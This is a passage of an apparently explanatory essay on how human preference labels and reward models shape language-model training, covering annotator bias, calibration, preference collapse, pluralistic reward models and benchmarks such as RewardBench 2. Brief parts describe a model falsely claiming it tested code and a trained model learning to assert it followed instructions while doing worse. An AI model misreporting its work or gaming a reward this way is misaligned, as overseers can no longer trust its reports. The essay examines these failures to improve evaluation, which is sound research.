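The simplest remedy is to show annotators the reference answer. The test with plain and hedged wording suggests that this keeps them from mistaking a hedge for an error. It does not help them judge whether the hedge was justified, and may make them worse at it. Once they know that Palau's capital is Ngerulmud, "I think" looks like needless hesitation, even if the model was close to guessing.

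The same problem affects any method that evaluates only correct answers. Suppose a model is right on 70 out of 100 similar questions. One version always gives its confidence as 70%, and another always gives it as 100%. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, uses the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

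| Stated confidence | Average over all 100 answers | Average over the 70 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

The honest version scores better over all the answers, but the overconfident version gets a perfect score when only correct answers are counted, because the filter has removed every case in which its confidence was misplaced. A developer who collects both-correct pairs to study honesty therefore needs separate evidence about the model's wrong answers. One option is to ask the model the same question 50 times and show annotators how often it gave each answer. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so the developer should also check how often it is right on similar questions when its answers are equally consistent.

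To judge citations, annotators need the relevant passage next to the claim, so they can tell whether it supports the claim without searching a long page. Miroyan and colleagues recommend measuring citation accuracy separately from people's votes. Their method of splitting answers into claims could automate much of this measurement, with people checking a sample of the verdicts.

Annotators need a record of the model's work to check its claims about what it did. Suppose a model submits the small-functions version of the room-booking program and says it tested both overlapping bookings and bookings that only touch. A log of its commands might show just one test, of overlapping bookings. The program may still be correct, but an annotator with the log can see in seconds that the claim about testing is false. Without the log, the false claim would probably make the answer more appealing.

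Even with this information, a single overall label would mix honesty with everything else. An annotator could notice the false claim about testing and still choose that answer because its explanation is clearer. A separate honesty score prevents this, but as with correctness ratings, the same person shouldn't give both the score and the overall label. Hosking and colleagues showed some workers answers to a different prompt. The workers marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, apparently because their bad general impression affected how they judged factuality, although the mismatch didn't affect whether the statements were true.

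Asking people to look for errors first brings their overall scores closer to the errors they find. In the same study, overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error when the workers who gave them had also checked for errors. Part of this effect may come from workers wanting to be consistent, and the check can't help with errors they overlook. But it adds little work, so it is worth trying with questions such as "Does the answer claim to have checked something?"

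Zhou and colleagues suggest training annotators to recognize their bias against uncertainty. They also consider swapping some labels in existing datasets, but warn that this could introduce new biases. A general instruction to favor hedged answers would also introduce a bias, because models would learn to hedge even on questions they reliably answer correctly.

Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately without using preference labels. Ulmer and colleagues describe several training methods that reward a model when its stated confidence matches whether it was right. These methods need questions with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong. Open questions, such as whether a business plan is sound, have no answer key, so developers still have to rely on people to judge whether the model sounds more confident than its evidence justifies.

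## What the reward model keeps of the labels

A reward model combines thousands of preference labels, so it can learn a quality that individual annotators judge poorly, but it can also learn a slight habit that many of them share.

### Pooling weak evidence

Suppose annotators can barely tell which of two correct programs is clearer and pick the clearer one only 60% of the time. Across 10,000 pairs, about 6,000 labels would favor the clearer program, which would almost never happen if annotators were guessing at random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60% corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 between the two programs. If the reward model can detect clarity from the text, it can score the clearer program higher nearly every time, making it more reliable than the annotators.

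This works because the annotators' mistakes were random and cancelled out, which shared mistakes don't do. Suppose the same annotators, when two programs are equally clear, choose the one with more comments 52% of the time. A check of 100 pairs wouldn't reveal this, because a 52–48 split could easily be luck. In 10,000 pairs, the same split is four standard errors away from even, and the reward model can learn it as a reward gap of 0.08.

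That is small next to 0.41, but GRPO, the training method described at the start, can amplify it by dividing rewards by the standard deviation of their group. If four of eight correct, equally clear programs have extra comments and so score 0.08 higher, those four get +1 after the division and the others get −1, the same values that passing and failing programs got in the earlier example. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which weakens the effect, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits it. Still, a small bias has the most influence when all the answers are correct, because no difference in correctness outweighs it, and it pushes in the same direction in every round of training.

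### When opposite tastes cancel out

Annotators may also have strong but opposite preferences about comments. If half have a score gap of +2 for heavily commented code and half have −2, the first half choose the commented program 88% of the time and the second half 12%. Overall it wins 50% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is zero, the same as if no annotator cared about comments.

| Annotators' own score gaps for heavily commented code | Share of labels favoring it | Fitted gap |
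|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 0 |
| +2 for half, −2 for half | 50% | 0 |
| +0.63 for everyone | 65% | 0.63 |
| +2 for 70%, −2 for 30% | 65% | 0.63 |

In the last row, 30% of annotators strongly dislike heavy commenting, but the reward model fits the same reward gap as for a group that mildly likes it.

The next stage of training can then remove the minority's choice, which researchers call preference collapse. If the drift penalty has weight β, the model that best balances score against drift multiplies its original odds of writing commented code by exp(gap/β). Starting from even odds with a gap of 0.63 and a β of 1, it would write commented code 65% of the time, matching the labels. Malik and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.05 in their training experiments, at which the odds would be about 290,000 to 1. Training usually stops well short of this optimum but moves towards it.

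Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose replacing the single reward model with several, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the reward models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of annotators prefer heavily commented code, reward models with a combined weight of 0.7 should score it higher. The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model. Users could see answers from several of these language models or pick the one that suits them, or the system could choose one at random according to the weights.

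The number of reward models needed depends on how much error the developer will accept, not on the number of annotators. The researchers prove that the number needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one in steps. The first reward model learns to predict the share of annotators who prefer each answer, and each later one learns to correct the remaining error.

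They tested this on four datasets, three with human labels. Sets of two to four reward models predicted the shares better than any single reward model could by predicting that everyone prefers the higher-scored answer. On a 70–30 pair, such a prediction has a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09. This baseline is easy to beat, because a single Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% exactly by fitting a score gap of 0.85. But a single score can't rank the commented program first for some people and second for others.

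Pairwise calibration doesn't solve the problem in the first two rows of the table. The labels split evenly whether annotators are indifferent or sharply divided, and the set of reward models has to split evenly too. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many combinations of individual tastes can produce the same shares. The method also preserves mistakes. If a fifth of annotators wrongly pick the slower program when asked which is faster, a calibrated set gives a weight of 0.2 to reward models that prefer the slower program. The method therefore suits questions of taste much better than measurable differences.

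### Several valid answers and near-identical answers

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe two situations in which people can reasonably disagree. A prompt may have several valid answers, such as "fall" and "summer" when someone asks for the best season. Or the answers may say nearly the same thing, such as "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris". In the paper's illustration, a reward model gives "Paris is the capital" a 71% chance of being preferred.

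To see how common such errors are, the researchers took 25 pairs from each of six datasets. Three annotators sorted the pairs and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The researchers then compared the average estimate with the prediction of a widely downloaded reward model.

| Type of pair | Correlation, ordinary training | Correlation, margin method |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid answers | 0.572 | 0.626 |
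| Prompt has one valid answer | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Answers are nearly identical | 0.631 | 0.652 |
| Answers clearly differ | 0.640 | 0.686 |

The reward model did worse when a prompt had several valid answers, but about equally well whether or not the answers were near-identical. The results therefore support only the first of the two proposed causes. The evidence is also indirect, because it uses three people's guesses about ten others instead of users' real preferences, and because the pair can include a bad answer even when the prompt has several valid ones. Some of the gap may come from the datasets, since the reward model had trained on data from four of the six.

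The margin method tries to make the reward model separate answers more when people would agree about them. For each training pair, the researchers sampled ten judgements from a language model, Llama 3 70B. If k of the ten favor the first answer, the margin is

m = |k − 5| / 5

so a 10–0 split gives 1, a 7–3 split gives 0.4 and a 5–5 split gives 0. The margin then goes into the usual loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

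When the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 with a margin of 0 and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the larger margin pushes the scores further apart. The loss on contested pairs doesn't change.

The improvements in the table are small for a test of 150 pairs. Ten samples from one language model measure that model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. The formula also ignores which answer the ten judgements favor. If all ten contradict the human label, the margin is still 1, so the reward model trains hardest on a label that may well be wrong. Padmakumar and colleagues used synthetic judgements only to save money and regard several human labels per pair as the better basis for the margin.

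### Learning how strong a preference is

*ResponseRank* also tries to recover how strong each preference was, but needs only a rough ordering. It groups comparisons so that a clue to strength should mean the same thing throughout a group. If the clue is response time, for instance, it groups each annotator's comparisons separately, because some people read faster than others. Within each group, the method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger score gaps.

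Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model currently gives the chosen answers leads of 1.7 and 0.5. The method adds a dummy entry with a lead of 0, which must always rank last. If the first comparison really was the stronger one, the probability of the correct ranking is

e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42

If the two leads were swapped, the probability would be only 0.17. Training raises this probability, so it rewards the model for getting right both the winners and the order of strength. With one comparison per group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

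The researchers tried three ways of ranking the pairs in MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2. Ranking pairs by how much the annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Ranking them by whether annotators had called their preference slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Ranking them by response time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded time also included filling in categories and writing justifications.

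When the method used agreement as its clue, it matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, however, so this doesn't amount to 30% fewer labels. The experiment doesn't show whether spreading the same number of labels over more pairs would have worked better.

Agreement among annotators is also an ambiguous sign of how strong a preference is. When half the annotators love heavy commenting and half hate it, agreement is low, and the method treats the pair as a weak preference. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer would show that both sides feel strongly, but the method would still fit one score per answer, so opposite preferences would still cancel out.

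### A test with several correct answers

RewardBench 2 includes a test, called Ties, of how reward models score equally good answers. It has 102 prompts, such as the request for a colour of the rainbow, each with several correct answers and several wrong ones. A reward model should meet two conditions:

- Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.
- The gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

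Suppose the correct answers "red", "green" and "blue" score 2.1, 1.9 and 0.7, and the wrong answer "pink" scores 0.5. The first condition holds because 0.7 is above 0.5. The second fails because the gap between correct and wrong answers is 0.2, while the correct answers spread over 1.4. Reinforcement learning would then reward a model seven times as much for switching from "blue" to "red" as for switching from "pink" to "blue". If "blue" scored 1.7 instead, the spread would be 0.4 and the gap 1.2, so both conditions would hold.

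The Ties score combines the two conditions. The table lists some of the models that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, with each model's Ties score and its average over all six parts of the benchmark.

| Model | Ties | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model trained for the study | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
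| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best overall average ranks in the middle on Ties, so a model that is good at spotting the best answer doesn't necessarily treat equally good answers evenly. Ties has only 102 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The models are also old, and current ones may do considerably better on Ties. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

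Training data can make a large difference to a reward model's score on Ties. A model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 after training on one collection of preferences, 56.0 after training on another, and 87.6 after training on both. A model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.1, 71.1 and 76.4 after the same three kinds of training. Each score comes from the best of several training runs, and the experiment doesn't show why combining the data helped Qwen so much more. It also doesn't test human labels specifically, because GPT-4o supplied the preferences in one of the collections.

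Many researchers treat equal scores as a fault. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) leaves out the Ties prompts, which need different scoring, and counts any tie for first place on other prompts as an error. *IRPM* (2026), which studies reward models that rate one answer at a time, breaks ties by averaging eight ratings of each answer. Both choices make sense when only one answer is right, but they would be harmful for pairs of equally good answers, where averaging can turn noise into a ranking. By contrast, *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) initially instructs a judge to keep the scores of correct answers close together and save larger gaps for wrong ones.

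### Differences that matter and differences that don't

A checker that gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 would pass the Ties test perfectly, but it could not pick the faster of two correct programs. To rank correct answers, a reward model has to ignore the difference between equally good answers, such as "red" and "green", but register the difference between a program that runs in 2 seconds and one that takes 40.

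A plain preference label doesn't show which kind of difference decided the choice. Making the reward model less sensitive to small differences would suppress habits that annotators share, such as favoring answers with more comments, but it would also suppress any real differences that annotators detect only slightly more often than chance.

A developer could test for both requirements at once by preparing four programs for each task: a correct one, a copy with different variable names, a correct one that takes ten times as long to run, and one with a bug. A good reward model would score the first two almost equally, the slow one clearly lower, and the one with the bug lowest. Each comparison has a known answer, so the test needs no preference labels.

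### Ratings from 25 people

When no measurement exists, many ratings per answer can at least show which answers people find similarly good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings for Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended requests. For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5. The researchers also collected 25 labels for each of ten pairs of answers per request.

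The researchers compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, four language-model judges and 56 ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, the score was how predictable the answer was to the model. The researchers then removed answers with unusually high or low ratings and repeated the comparison on the rest, which were similar in quality.

| Source of the score | Correlation, all 750 answers | Correlation, 598 similar answers |
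|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.462 | 0.351 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.399 | 0.266 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 reward model | 0.386 | 0.239 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.084 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4o judging overall quality | 0.434 | 0.277 |
| Predictability to Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.400 | 0.298 |

Even on the full set, predictability alone tracked people's ratings better than five of the six reward models did. This fits the earlier evidence of typicality bias, with the same caveat about badly written answers.

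The correlations fell when Jiang and colleagues removed the most extreme ratings, as correlations almost always do. If ratings follow a bell curve, removing the most extreme 20% lowers a correlation of 0.46 to about 0.33, even if the reward model is equally accurate throughout. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the narrower range of ratings accounts for most of the decline for the models in the table. The decline therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that reward models are worse at judging answers of similar quality, though the weak correlations still matter to anyone who wants to rank such answers.

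The ratings also measure quality rather than correctness, because the requests have no single right answer. They are closest to taste pairs, and here too an average can hide disagreement among raters. For example, two answers both average 3 if every rater gives the first a 3, while half give the second a 1 and half give it a 5.

### Loss of variety

Most of the same paper is about how similar language models' answers have become. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group used weaving instead. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2.

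In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged three of the paper's claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that the metaphors don't form two groups. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, with many other images appearing occasionally. They also objected to the baseline, because answers to the same request share a topic and style even when their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

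The third dispute is over the remedy. Jiang and colleagues argued for changes to training after one sampling method meant to produce more varied answers had little effect. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers, by the same kind of measure, just by rewording the request, such as by asking for an original metaphor without clichés. They didn't establish whether these answers were as good. In their critique, they also didn't address the ratings from 25 people or the comparison with reward models.

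Neither paper shows that preference labels caused the repetition, and neither has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison, so people asked for a metaphor about time might also mostly choose a river. Preference collapse is a plausible contributor, because training could turn a small lead for the river in the labels into a near-certainty. Repetition is a problem for someone who asks for ten slogans and gets ten versions of the most popular one, but not for someone who needs only one good program to sort a list.

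### Scoring named criteria separately

A developer can avoid some of these problems by scoring each criterion separately. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, have one language model write a list of criteria from the prompt alone, before it has seen any answers. Some are hard rules, which an answer either meets or doesn't, and others are principles with scores from 0 to 100. A second model judges each answer on its own and can run short programs to check things like word counts. The total is

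score = number of hard rules met + (average principle score) / 101

The second term is always below 1, so good style can't make up for a broken rule. Suppose both room-booking programs meet all three hard rules. If the dense loop gets 90 for speed and 60 for ease of change, its total is 3.74. The version with small functions gets 60 and 95, for a total of 3.77. A program that breaks one rule gets at most 2.99.

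If the hard rules capture correctness and the judge applies them properly, this guarantees the first Ties condition but not the second. A correct program with poor style might score 3.1, much closer to a broken one at 2.99 than to a correct one at 3.77. Tao and colleagues' combination of automatic checks and reward scores, described earlier, avoids this by keeping the scores of correct and wrong answers in two narrow bands that are far apart.

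Separate scores can also miss what people care about. When Liu and Wang applied the method to 41,388 existing preference pairs, they discarded 27%, mostly because the rejected answer had the higher total score. In those cases, the label may be wrong, the judge may have made a mistake, or the list may lack the criterion that decided the choice. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), adding up points for named criteria left 5.8% of answer pairs tied on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts. The tied answers might be equally good, or they might differ in something the list omits.

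Using preference labels to improve the list has its own risk. Liu and Wang trained the model that writes the criteria to produce lists that better predicted people's preferences. The new lists did so, but they matched expert-written criteria less closely. In another experiment, they trained a language model with the most accurate rival reward model, which compares pairs of answers using written criteria. The language model learned to output claims that it had followed the instructions, and it did worse than before on a test of whether it had. A reward model can therefore become better at predicting labels while becoming a worse guide to the quality the developer wants.

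People still have to decide how much each criterion counts, and separate scores can recover disagreements about this that a single score loses. For example, software can count the comments in code, and the count is the same for everyone, but its weight is positive for annotators who like heavy commenting and negative for those who don't. A developer can estimate these weights from ordinary preference labels if each annotator labels enough pairs and the dataset records who gave each label. Storing an anonymous annotator number takes almost no effort during collection, but nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the choices afterwards.
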